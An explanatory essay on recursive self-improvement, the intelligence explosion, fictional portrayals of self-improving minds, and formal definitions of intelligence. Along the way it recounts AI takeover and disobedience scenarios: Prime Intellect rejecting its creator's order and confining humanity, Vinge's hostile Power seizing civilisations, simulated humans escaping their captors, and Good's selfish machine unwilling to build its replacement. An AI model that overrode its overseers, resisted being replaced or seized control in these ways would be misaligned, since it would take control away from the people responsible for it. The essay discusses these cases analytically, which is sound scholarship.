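# Recursive self-improvement and the definition of intelligence

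## What is recursive self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which a system's improvements also make it better at making further improvements. The usual example is an artificial intelligence (AI) that does AI research. It designs a better AI researcher, which can then design an even better one. The term covers both a program that changes itself and one that builds its successor. Some writers expect the process to end in an intelligence explosion, in which capability rises very fast and produces a superintelligence, a mind that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly all intellectual work. Others expect the gains to shrink, or doubt that anyone has described the process clearly enough to predict anything from it.

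### Where the idea comes from

The mathematician I. J. Good, a former colleague of Alan Turing, made the argument several times before it took its best-known form. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, a report for IBM, Good (1959) wrote that a good enough machine could work on designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) described how this might happen. People would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. By spending many times more, they could match the latent intelligence of a baby, and by spending slightly more again, that of Newton as a baby. They would then educate this machine, teach it how it works, and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. Good guessed that this would happen in 1978. He accepted that machine intelligence might have a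 ceiling, but thought it unlikely.

In the passage that later writers quote, Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". Good concluded that an intelligence explosion was certain to follow and that, provided the machine was docile enough to tell people how to control it, they would never need to invent anything else.

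In this passage, Good assumes that one can rank machines by intelligence, and that "better" means the same thing at every step. He treats design as a matter of thinking, although real designs also need experiments, factories and money. His inference covers only one step, from the first machine to a better one, while an explosion needs many steps, each large enough to make the next one possible. Good also thought it more likely than not that the machine would be built in the twentieth century. That forecast was wrong, but the error counts against his timing more than against his argument.

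Part of the idea goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1958 his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching a "singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) repeats the story and notes that von Neumann still seemed to have ordinary progress in mind, rather than superhuman intellect. Von Neumann's work on self-reproducing machines is closer to recursive self-improvement. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) recounts his view that a machine below some critical size can only build machines simpler than itself, while one above that size can build machines of equal or greater complexity, in a process that can become explosive.

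Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity. He argued that once such intelligence drives progress, that progress will include creating even more intelligent minds in even less time. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He thought it might come from AI, large computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biological enhancement of the brain.

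The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the idea its present name and a more definite mechanism. In a mailing-list message, *Re: AI*, Yudkowsky (1999) said he had invented the term "seed AI" for a program that understands its own source code and can rewrite it. The program redesigns itself to be more intelligent, uses its new intelligence to redesign itself again, and continues until it reaches the limits of its hardware or learns to build new hardware at the molecular scale. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined a seed AI as one designed for "recursive self-improvement" and said the most likely outcome was an extremely rapid rise to superintelligence.

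### Improving at tasks and improving at improving

Self-improvement is recursive when a system gets better at improving itself. Most software that learns does not do this. A chess program that practises against itself, for example, gets better at chess but not at designing chess programs. In *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, Yampolskiy (2015) distinguished three levels of self-improvement, summarised by Zhang and colleagues. At the lowest level, a program only modifies its own code, as some computer viruses do to escape detection. Weak self-improvement raises performance within a fixed method and has diminishing returns. Strong self-improvement raises the ability to improve. Zhang and colleagues judged in July 2026 that no deployed system had convincingly reached the strong level.

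Recursive improvement can make a program's gains grow, but it does not guarantee that they will. Suppose a program scores 100 on some measure of ability. With ordinary improvement, it gains 10 points every round. With recursive improvement, a higher score makes it better at finding the next gain, so it gains 10 percent of its current score each round: 10 points, then 11, then 12.1. But if each improvement is also 20 percent harder to find than the one before, while the program's skill at finding improvements still rises by 10 percent a round, its gains shrink by about 8 percent a round.

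| Rounds completed | Fixed gain | Recursive gain | Recursive, with problems getting harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 121 | 119 |
| 10 | 200 | 259 | 170 |
| 50 | 600 | 11,739 | 218 |

The program in the last column does improve its ability to improve, but it falls behind the one that gains a steady 10 points, and it never passes 220. An intelligence explosion is therefore one possible result of recursive self-improvement and does not follow from the definition. The length of a round also matters. If each round takes ten years, the program in the third column needs five centuries to reach 11,739. In *From AGI to ASI*, a report from Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) accept that the loop could in principle produce growth faster than exponential, but say that in finite systems friction usually slows such growth into an S-shaped curve, and that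 nobody knows where the slowdown would begin for automated AI research.

Human history is harder to classify, since the answer depends on whether tools count as part of the system being improved. An entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, describes human progress as self-improvement without recursion, because people hand down knowledge but still make discoveries with the same kind of brain they had fifty thousand years ago. One could reply that writing, mathematics and laboratories made people much better at discovery. If these tools count, humanity has been improving its ability to improve for millennia.

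### How a model can build its successor

Yudkowsky's seed AI was supposed to read and edit its own source code. The leading AI systems of 2026 don't fit that picture well, because little of what they can do comes from code that anyone wrote. They are neural networks, programs whose behaviour comes from a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. During training, software runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the target, and adjusts each weight slightly to reduce the error. A language model, such as Anthropic's Claude, is a neural network trained this way to continue text. Developers usually add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and training makes the kinds of output that scored well more likely.

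All this takes compute, the amount of processing used to train or run a system. Better methods get more capability from the same amount of compute, which researchers call a gain in algorithmic efficiency. Genewein and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to match a well-known image-recognition network from 2012 has fallen about threefold a year.

Search means generating possible steps or solutions and testing them. In Yudkowsky's example of noughts and crosses, a program can go through the nine first moves, then the seventy-two sequences of two moves, and so on until it has followed every possible game to its end. A chain of thought is the reasoning that a language model writes out before its answer. Distillation means training a model to give directly the answers that a slower process or a larger model produced.

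A model can help build its successor by writing the training software, producing or selecting the training examples, or finding methods that raise algorithmic efficiency. Genewein and colleagues think it plausible that models already contribute by making better training data. None of this requires a model to change its own weights, because the improvement appears in its successor.

### What the "self" refers to

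The word "self" can mean a program that edits its own code, as in a seed AI, or a line of models in which each builds the next. Good had already considered the difference in 1962, when he wrote that a selfish machine might not want to design a better machine to replace it, and that the remedy was to let it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, was referring to a line of models when he wrote that each version of Claude could one day build the next without human involvement, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026).

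In a still wider sense, the system that improves itself is a whole laboratory, including its staff, models, data and chips. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told the Los Angeles Times in *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (September 2026) that people have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. In this sense, recursive self-improvement is already an ordinary part of AI development.

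AI companies disagree about what "recursive self-improvement" means. Some count any contribution by AI to improving models, the Los Angeles Times reported, while others reserve the term for AI that does all the work itself. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, uses a strict definition, in which a system designs and develops its successor fully autonomously. The company said it had not reached that point. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that each of xAI's Grok models "is built by the one before it", and then that the process was not yet fully automated. OpenAI has written of "full" recursive self-improvement, which implies a partial kind. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, researchers in China have proposed a five-level scale, from human-led development to systems that improve how they improve themselves.

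Some of this disagreement is about two separate properties, autonomy and recursion. Autonomy depends on how much of the work people still do, and recursion on whether each gain makes the next one easier. A laboratory full of people could have a strongly recursive loop, and a fully automated system could keep running without getting any better at research. So when a company announces that recursive self-improvement has begun, or is two years away, the statement means little unless readers know which property the company means.

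In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for Tech Policy Press, Eryk Salvaggio (2026) argues that the problem goes deeper than loose usage and asks what exactly the "self" is. Any improvement loop needs something to produce a signal that separates better from worse. Machines can often check answers in programming and mathematics, and reinforcement learning on such answers explains many recent gains. Salvaggio argues that these gains do not show that models are advancing in the other abilities that self-improvement would require. A group of AI agents usually consists of copies with the same training, and they converge when left to work from their own output. Salvaggio cites a study from the summer of 2026 in which agents took on the research questions of unpublished papers. They managed the engineering but did not recognise when an approach had failed and they needed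 to start over.

The objection is strongest against the idea of a single sealed program that improves itself. It is weaker against a laboratory, which keeps adding new experiments, data and human judgement, and the study shows the limits of particular models at one date. But saying that a laboratory can improve itself is a different claim, because what improves is then an organisation, and it can improve only as fast as its people and its supply of chips allow. Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that a system cannot recursively self-improve unless it can also enhance its own training and hardware and test the result exhaustively in the real world.

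### What is supposed to grow

Wherever one draws the boundary, an intelligence explosion requires the intelligence inside it to grow, but the people who developed the idea meant different things by "intelligence". Good's definition sets a threshold, being better than any human at everything, but gives no way to measure intelligence beyond it. Von Neumann said he knew no adequate name for the quantity that increases when a machine builds a better one, and settled on "complication", by which he meant the potential to do things. Vinge distinguished a mind that merely runs faster from one that thinks better, and asked whether a thousand years of a dog's life, lived at high speed, would add up to any human insight.

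In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2002) described intelligence as a system of many interdependent parts and rejected the search for a single essence. He also expected that an AI with any intelligence, however primitive, could use it to build more. The two views are compatible, but the first makes the second harder to establish, because growth in some parts need not strengthen the parts the AI uses to improve itself.

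The hypothetical program with a score of 100 has the same problem. If the score measures speed, a score of 11,739 describes a machine that is about a hundred times faster but makes the same mistakes. If it is the percentage of correct answers on an exam, it cannot rise above 100. If it measures skill at designing AI systems, the loop makes sense, but the score does not show how good the machine would be at medicine or politics.

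## How have stories and philosophers pictured minds that improve themselves?

Anyone who writes a story about a self-improving mind has to decide what improves, because the character must be able to do something afterwards that it couldn't do before. The writer must also decide what starts the process, how fast it goes and where it ends. Writers have made these choices very differently, and some imagined obstacles that Good's 1965 argument leaves out.

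### How the improvement starts and what stops it

Roger Williams tells the version closest to Good's in *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*. A programmer named Lawrence builds a computer from ten million processors and binds it with Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to harm a human or to let one come to harm through inaction. The computer, Prime Intellect, works out a new physics that lets it move matter at will. It scans a nearby hospital, where a nurse has just given a 106-year-old woman an overdose of morphine. Prime Intellect restarts her heart and removes the drug molecule by molecule, but it can't watch over her and study human physiology at the same time. A subprogram that tries random associations finds the solution, which is for Prime Intellect to use its new powers on itself.

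Prime Intellect's first round of self-improvement takes about twenty minutes. It repeatedly copies its own circuits into a metre-long silicon crystal, producing a block nearly ten times as powerful as the original machine. The design stays the same, and Williams remarks that Lawrence could have done as much with another hundred million processors. Yet once the machine expands into the crystal, fuzzy concepts become clear to it and hard tasks trivial, so Williams is assuming that enough extra processing brings better understanding.

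The First Law drives this growth, and none of the Three Laws limits it. When Lawrence tries to forbid the machine to alter people's surroundings without their permission, it rejects the order because it is already saving a life. According to TV Tropes' entry on *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*, the machine later shuts humanity inside an artificial paradise so that nobody can come to harm.

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem imagined a far more dangerous kind of self-improvement. In *Golem XIV*, the last part of his *Imaginary Magnitude*, the United States spends $276 billion on computers meant to plan wars, but they turn out to be philosophers. The fourteenth machine in the Golem series ends up at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where it lectures about itself. Golem describes what would happen if someone enlarged a human brain, which it places at zero on a scale. The brain's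 intelligence would rise for a while, but then the brain would enter a "zone of silence", where it is too large to work in the old way and can't yet work in a new one. Natural evolution never crosses this zone, because an animal that loses its abilities dies. Golem crossed its first zone by dividing itself into a part that did the rebuilding and a part that was rebuilt. It also set up a rescue routine in case the attempt failed, but learned afterwards that the routine could not have worked.

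Golem explains that no mind can know in advance whether it will get through the next zone or be trapped there. A mind can describe itself only as well as its level allows, and building the next level takes means that only the next level has. Golem compares this to a club whose entrance fee is always more than the candidate is carrying. Each zone also has more than one way through, and some lead to minds that can never grow again, much as insects got stuck with external skeletons. Golem XIII rose higher than its successor and then disintegrated, which its builders took for a manufacturing defect. A rival machine called Honest Annie got one zone further and stopped answering people. Golem has chosen to halt because taking any one route would mean giving up all the others.

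Karolina Owczarek, in *Rozum wyzwolony*, reads Golem as an example of the technological singularity. That reading fits Honest Annie's disappearance, but Lem's account of how a mind gets there conflicts with the usual one. Good's chain of ever better machines works only if each machine can tell that its design for the next one is an improvement, but Golem can't tell whether a change is an improvement until the change is over.

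In Ted Chiang's *Understand* (1991), a drug enables a human mind to improve itself. Leon Greco nearly drowns under ice, and doctors treat his brain damage with "hormone K", which raises his intelligence far above normal. In the story, the hormone works by adding synapses, the connections between nerve cells, but Bowdoin College's *Dissecting the Neuroscience Behind Ted Chiang's Understand* disputes this explanation. Greco escapes his doctors and the CIA and takes a fourth dose. At first the self-improvement loop is weak, because his intelligence helps him get more of the hormone but not improve it. By the end he can watch his own thinking, and he concludes that a human brain will not support the fully self-knowing mind he wants. He plans a burst of new technology to get around this limit, as the *notes on Ted Chiang's Understand* recount, but another patient, Reynolds, kills him first.

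In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), Vinge made the limit on intelligence a law of nature. The galaxy is divided into zones that determine how intelligent anything inside them can become. Earth lies in the Slow Zone, where no machine can exceed human intelligence. In the outermost region, the Transcend, godlike minds called Powers arise and disappear. Human researchers open an ancient archive just inside the Transcend and follow its instructions, which wakes a hostile Power. It matures within days and takes over whole civilisations. The heroes stop it with a device that expands the Slow Zone outwards to cover the Power, which can't exist there.

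### Thinking faster and grasping whole patterns

Golem can put thoughts into words up to 400,000 times as fast as a person. At that rate it would get through a year of human thinking in about eighty seconds. Lem treats speed as the less interesting difference. In Golem's account, a human genius has a mind shaped like a key, which opens whatever locks it happens to fit. Golem uses no keys and instead conducts its research inside itself, through what it calls a hybrid of thinking about a thing and creating it. It admits that this explains about as much as a man could explain of his own anatomy to an amoeba.

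For Lem, intelligence comes in distinct kinds, and a mind on one level is not simply faster than the mind below. He had earlier suggested, in the *Votum separatum* passage of his book *Summa Technologiae*, that the absence of alien signals would be easier to understand if there were countless types of intelligence instead of one. Writing Golem's lecture persuaded Lem that a brain could exist without a personality. Golem says that to become a person it would have to degrade itself intellectually.

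Chiang's Greco improves at seeing patterns. He learns physical skills in two or three attempts that normally take thousands, and he begins to see single structures, which he calls gestalts, running through whole fields of knowledge. After the fourth dose, "the entire universe verges on resolving itself into a picture". When he meets Reynolds, the two men barely need to talk. Reynolds sums up a new insight in sociology in five words. Greco answers with seven, using four to show how his version differs and three to state a consequence that isn't obvious. Reynolds then kills him with a single word, "Understand". Greco's mind collapses when he works out what the command means from clues Reynolds has planted.

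In a passage quoted in the *notes on Ted Chiang's Understand*, Greco says each of the five words gives him a logical toehold that he can climb once he has extracted everything implied by the words before it. He is describing step-by-step inference, done very fast by someone who needs few hints. An outside observer would find it hard to distinguish this from a mind that reaches conclusions without going through the steps, an idea that some people have since proposed as a definition of intelligence.

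Peter Watts, a Canadian novelist who trained as a marine biologist, separated intelligence from conscious reasoning more thoroughly. In *Blindsight* (2006), a spaceship's crew meets aliens that solve hard problems without being conscious, and Watts raises the possibility that consciousness hinders a mind more than it helps. In *Echopraxia* (2014), the rewired brains of an order of monks join into a single mind. Their discoveries come to them as something like religious revelation, and other people can confirm that the results work but can't follow how the monks reached them. Watts's minds owe their abilities to surgery, genetic engineering or evolution, so neither book describes a runaway loop of self-improvement. But the monks raise a practical question about any mind that did improve that way, which is how anyone else would find its mistakes.

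### Writing a character more intelligent than the author

An author can usually give a character a brilliant idea only by having the idea first. Vinge ran into this difficulty early in his career, when he had sold a story about a chimpanzee with artificially raised intelligence and wanted to follow it with one about a human. The editor John W. Campbell turned the second story down, telling him that neither he nor anyone else could write it. In his 1993 essay on the singularity, Vinge wrote that science fiction writers had come up against an opaque wall across the future for this reason. A contributor to the science fiction magazine *Lightspeed* describes the same problem in stories about aliens, which tend to revert to human ways of thinking because the writer has only human thoughts to put into them.

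Speed is the easiest part of superhuman intelligence to fake in fiction, because an author can spend a week on a reply that the character gives in a second. An author who knows how the plot ends can also make a character look far-sighted. Neither method produces an idea that the author could never have had. Chiang deals with this by reporting results without their content. His character Greco mentions achievements in mathematics and a poem of great complexity, but the *notes on Ted Chiang's Understand* point out that he never sets out the mathematics, quotes the poem, or says anything that Chiang could not have written.

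Lem makes Golem talk down to its audience. He attributes the preface to the lectures to an MIT scientist, who explains that most of Golem's remarks are unsuitable for publication, either because nobody alive would understand them or because they need too much specialist knowledge. Golem relies on metaphors and warns its listeners that it will eventually retract them. Honest Annie, an even more intelligent machine, doesn't speak in the lectures.

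Other writers tell the story from the point of view of the people left behind. In Chiang's *The Evolution of Human Science* (2000), a new kind of human has taken over research, and ordinary scientists are reduced to interpreting its work. Parents can let their children develop into these metahumans, but the children will then "grow incomprehensible to them" (quoted in a SuperSummary study guide). The narrator's job in *Blindsight* is to relay the conclusions of specialists whose thinking he does not understand. Vinge's zones also solve the problem, by letting him set most of the action where people can still affect the outcome.

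### Speed, numbers and quality

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described three kinds of superintelligence in *Superintelligence* (2014). A speed superintelligence can do everything a human intellect can do, only much faster. In Bostrom's example, a simulated human brain running at ten thousand times the normal rate could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many lesser minds, organised so well that they far outperform any existing group across many general fields. It does best on problems that split into parts. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter.

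Prime Intellect's first upgrade adds processing power, so it is mostly an example of speed. The Tines in *A Fire Upon the Deep* are a small-scale example of collective intelligence. They are doglike animals that live in packs, and each pack is one person. An animal separated from its pack can hardly think. Golem and Greco are attempts to portray intelligence of higher quality.

Bostrom argued that a superintelligence of any of these forms could, given time, develop the technology to create the others. If so, it matters less which comes first. But the argument assumes that enough fast or well-organised human-like thinking would discover how to build a better kind of mind. Lem's Golem denies this, saying that each level needs means it doesn't yet have. Vinge's question about a dog's mind running at high speed raises a similar doubt. Bostrom's definition of quality does little to settle the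 matter, because it relies on the word "smarter" without defining it. He supports it mainly by comparing humans with other animals, which makes it plausible that differences in quality exist but gives no way to measure them above the human level.

Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) uses a story to argue about how much fast thinkers could achieve. In its world, the average person has what we would call an IQ of 140, and one person in a thousand is a potential Einstein. One night the stars begin to flicker, changing once per second. After about a month and a half, the flickering stops for ten years. By then people have received 4,194,304 bits, which form a grid of 512 by 256 cells. Scientists study the data for those ten years and arrive at two main theories. One is that the grid is a flat picture of objects in a five-dimensional space. The other is that it encodes a cellular automaton,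 a pattern of cells that changes by fixed rules.

A second grid arrives, and its first 128 bits are enough to favour the five-dimensional space. After the third, the physicists have to make a major change to the equations of motion, and the fifth looks almost exactly as they expect. Much later, people discover that beings in the five-dimensional world are simulating this world and trying to teach its inhabitants to say "rock". Humanity studies their psychology, persuades them to provide an internet connection and builds nanotechnology in their world. This takes half a billion years for the humans and three days for the aliens.

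If the alien day is as long as ours, the humans are thinking about sixty billion times faster than their captors. They are also somewhat more intelligent than real people, and there is a whole planet of them. Yudkowsky distinguishes "smarter" from "faster" in the last line, but the humans in the story are both, and most of their advantage comes from speed and numbers. He wants readers to conclude that the limit on what a mind can learn from a given amount of data is enormously higher than what humans achieve, although people assume the two are close. The limit exists because one more bit can't be expected to rule out more than half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are.

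He illustrates this with a superintelligence that watches a falling apple through a webcam. He writes that by the third frame it would have thought of general relativity, perhaps not as its leading theory but as one under direct consideration. That qualification matters because relativistic effects at the Earth's surface are about one part in a billion, far too small for a webcam to detect. The superintelligence could get the idea of Einstein's theory from the film, but could not use the film to show that it was better than Newton's. It would need some other reason to prefer one theory, such as a judgement about which is simpler.

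Williams had put this difficulty into his plot. Prime Intellect thinks of six to ten ways to reconcile a strange laboratory effect with quantum mechanics and knows that one must be right, but can't tell which. It has to ask Lawrence for the company's test results, and then it finds the answer in less than a minute. In a case like this, a faster mind would sooner reach the point where it has to wait for an experiment. The humans in *That Alien Message* also gain a great deal from reading about experiments the aliens have already done.

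### What fiction can establish

Yudkowsky had himself warned against using stories as evidence. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), he complained that discussions of AI kept starting from films such as *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*, as if these were reports of past cases. An author picks events because they make a good story, so the events in a story don't show what is likely. A forecaster can also give a rapid takeover a probability of 10 percent, while a novelist has to decide whether it happens. Even readers who know that a plot is invented may start from it when they estimate what will happen, and adjust too little.

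In his notes on the novel, Williams says that in his first outline, from 1982, it took a couple of thousand years to get from faster-than-light communication to control over physical reality. When he wrote the book in 1994, he shortened this to a few years. Nothing about computers explains the change. He also calls his account of how AI develops not very realistic, and says that he needed it for the plot. Any impression readers got from the novel of how fast self-improvement would go therefore comes from a decision about pacing.

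Authors don't necessarily share their characters' views. Lem shared many of Golem's opinions about the accidental origin of humans but rejected its view that human emotions are redundant, and Chiang later wrote an essay arguing against the idea of self-improving machines.

Stories are worth taking seriously here because some of them work as thought experiments, which is how the artist Agnieszka Kurant described Chiang's stories in a conversation with him, published as Chiang and Kurant's *Technological Futures* (2024). A thought experiment doesn't need to be probable. If someone claims that one thing must follow from another, a coherent counterexample shows that the claim needs a further premise. Lem's *Golem XIV* offers a counterexample to the claim that a mind able to improve itself once could go on doing so. It describes a mind that gets through one barrier by luck and has no way to know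 whether it would survive the next, and there is no obvious contradiction in that. So a defender of the intelligence explosion has to give some reason to think that real minds can foresee the effects of their own redesign, or can at least test a new version and go back to the old one if it fails. The story is not evidence of how likely such barriers are.

This only works for the parts that an author spells out. Lem explains why growth might stall, so a reader can look for flaws in his reasoning. Yudkowsky gives the number of bits and what people infer from each grid, although he also invented an alien physics that they could decode. Chiang says that five words can carry a new insight into society, but he doesn't say what the words are, so nobody can check.

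## How can intelligence be defined for minds that are not human?

Definitions of intelligence differ even on simple cases, and three examples illustrate most of the differences. The first is a chess engine such as IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997 but could do nothing except play chess. The second is an imaginary slow reasoner, which always finds the best possible answer but takes billions of years to do so. The third is a new player, a person who has never seen a particular board game but learns to play it decently in one evening.

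### What intelligence tests measure in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reviews later research on this pattern. Because nearly all the tests correlate positively, a statistician can combine a person's scores into one average, weighted to capture as much of the variation between people as possible. Psychologists call this number g, for general intelligence. It typically accounts for 40 to 60 percent of the variation. Independently built sets of tests yield versions of g that correlate above 0.95, and g strongly predicts how people do in education and at work.

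The leading theory puts g at the top of a hierarchy, with broad abilities below it and dozens of narrow ones below those. The broad abilities include fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and crystallised knowledge (what a person has already learned). Nearly all major IQ tests now follow this scheme, according to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025).

The correlations between test scores need not have a single cause in the brain. Krakauer notes that they also arise if the tests draw on overlapping samples of many small abilities, or if abilities help one another to develop. Spearman thought there was a single cause, which he called mental energy. François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), compared g to physical fitness. People who run fast also tend to swim well and do more sit-ups, so one could calculate a general fitness factor, but a high score on it wouldn't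 mean that a person could function on the surface of Venus.

The general intelligence factor, g, describes how people differ from one another, and machines may differ in other ways. A person learns to play chess well by using abilities that also serve other purposes, so the skill is evidence of those abilities. An engineer can give a machine the same skill without giving it those abilities. Machines can also be built this way for intelligence tests. Legg and Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), point out that a set of special-purpose programs for number series, shapes and verbal analogies might get a respectable IQ score and be almost useless at anything else.

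An IQ test suits the new player best, because tests of fluid reasoning also consist of unfamiliar problems. The chess engine can't take one. The slow reasoner's IQ would depend on the time limit, because it would get full marks on an untimed test and zero on a timed one.

Whether machines have something like g is partly an empirical question. Krakauer tested this by treating language models as the people and benchmarks as the tests. Among 19 models with scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, one factor accounted for 90 percent of the variation, far more than in humans. On a set of four benchmarks, the share fell from 92 percent for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64 percent for those released after reasoning models arrived in September 2024. The last group contained just four models, so the fall is only suggestive. The 90 percent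 is also weaker evidence of g than it seems, because the models come from different years and later ones are better at everything, which would produce a strong common factor even if the abilities were unrelated. Developers also train their models on much the same text and aim at the same benchmarks.

### Reaching goals in every possible environment

Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter wanted a definition of intelligence that would apply equally to a fly, a person and a program. They condensed about seventy existing definitions into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this definition into an equation.

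In their set-up, an agent is anything that chooses actions. An environment is anything that answers each action with an observation and a reward, which is a number. Chess is an environment, and so is guessing how a coin will land. The agent and the environment take turns, and the agent tries to collect as much reward as it can. Legg and Hutter define its universal intelligence as

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

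Here $\pi$ is the agent and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ is its universal intelligence. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and in which the total reward never exceeds 1, and $\mu$ is one of these environments. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in $\mu$. $K(\mu)$ is the complexity of $\mu$, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ weights each expected reward and halves with every extra bit, and $\sum$ adds up the weighted rewards over all the environments.

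Infinitely many environments can't all have the same weight, so Legg and Hutter give the most weight to simple ones. They base this on Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the facts. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, most people say 10. A more complicated formula fits the four numbers just as well and gives 58 as the next, but 58 would be wrong on an IQ test. Legg and Hutter want agents that prefer simple explanations to score higher on average, even though the simplest explanation will sometimes be wrong.

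Suppose there were only two environments, chess and an alternation game, adapted from an example of theirs, in which the agent presses "up" or "down" and earns a reward whenever it switches. Suppose also that the shortest program for the alternation game is 3 bits long and the shortest for chess is 10 bits (real programs would be much longer). The weights are then 1/8 and 1/1,024. The chess engine earns the full reward of 1 at chess and nothing in the alternation game, where it sends the same signal every time. A simple learner, which tries actions and repeats the ones that were rewarded, earns 0.9 in the alternation game and 0.1 at chess.

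| Agent | Reward, alternation game | Reward, chess | Universal intelligence | The same, if chess took 3 bits and the alternation game 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.125 |
| Simple learner | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.113 | 0.013 |

With the original lengths, the learner scores more than a hundred times as high as the engine. Legg and Hutter likewise rank Deep Blue below a program that does little more than keep a table of which actions have led to rewards.

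Slow reasoning doesn't lower an agent's score on Legg and Hutter's measure, because the environment always waits for the agent's move, even if it thinks for a billion years. The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, a theoretical design of Hutter's that no computer could run. Before each action, AIXI considers every environment that fits what it has seen so far, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and picks the action with the best expected reward across all possible futures. Learning quickly raises an agent's score, because the rewards it misses while learning lower its total. Legg and Hutter suspect that humans might not score very highly over all environments, because so much of the human brain is specialised for human senses.

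One objection to the definition is that nobody can calculate the score, because no general procedure finds the shortest program for every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this, but reply that a definition doesn't have to be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any pattern, although they can only check for some patterns. Researchers can also estimate the score by running an agent in a large sample of simulated environments. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) looks at how to turn the definition into a practical test.

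The choice of weights is a bigger problem, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in or, formally, on the reference machine that runs it. In a language where "play chess" is a single command, chess might be the simple environment, and the engine would then score higher than the learner, as the last column of the table shows. Legg and Hutter knew this, but expected switching between simple reference machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents.

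Leike and Hutter, in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), proved that the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score on the Legg-Hutter measure of intelligence almost arbitrarily. For any rule of behaviour that a computer can follow, such as always pressing "up", a reference machine can be chosen that gives a huge weight to one environment. That environment behaves normally while the agent follows the rule, but gives no more reward once the agent breaks the rule. On such a machine, always pressing "up" can score as close as one likes to the maximum, and AIXI as close as one likes to the minimum. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

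Their reference machine is contrived, but requiring a natural one would not settle which machine to use. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that if a machine is called natural because another machine can imitate it with a short program, the other machine still has to be chosen. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging intelligence by decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. So the equation makes the definition of intelligence precise, but somebody still has to decide which environments matter most.

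Legg and Hutter deliberately leave how much computation an agent uses out of their definition of universal intelligence. They write that they don't care whether it uses a clever algorithm or an unfeasibly large table of stored answers, as long as it succeeds. A program that rewrote itself to give the same answers a thousand times faster would therefore gain no universal intelligence, even though it could then do AI research a thousand times faster. The definition could take speed into account by making every turn last one second and treating silence as a move, but then a slow reasoner that had ranked at the top would drop to somewhere near the bottom.

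### Putting the cost of thinking into the definition

Yudkowsky did take resources into account in a 2008 essay, which defined intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimisation. By optimisation he meant steering events towards preferred outcomes, and he proposed measuring it by how unlikely an outcome at least as good would be by chance. If there are 1,024 possible outcomes and only four are at least as good as the one achieved, a random choice would do as well once in 256 tries. Since 256 is 2 to the power of 8, the achievement is worth 8 bits. Efficiency is this measure divided by the resources used, and "cross-domain" means that the optimisation works in many fields.

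The chess engine is a powerful optimiser but fails the cross-domain condition. The slow reasoner works in every field, but it uses so much time that its efficiency is close to zero. The new player meets both conditions, because no one designed her for this game and she needs only an evening.

Dividing by resources creates its own problem. Legg and Hutter imagine a rat that can learn and solve problems as well as a human. Because the rat's brain is smaller, a strict ratio would make it more intelligent than the human, but few people would call it that. The number of bits also depends on how one counts the outcomes and whose preferences one uses, much as universal intelligence depends on the choice of reference machine.

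The AI researcher Pei Wang went further and made scarcity part of the definition of intelligence. His 1995 definition, which Legg and Hutter quote, is the ability to adapt to an environment with too little knowledge and too few resources. The new player fits this definition because she doesn't know the best strategy, can't work it out in the time she has, and has to move anyway. The slow reasoner doesn't fit it, however good its answers, because it never has to manage with too little. The chess engine has to move before the clock runs out, but it doesn't fit either because it doesn't adapt.

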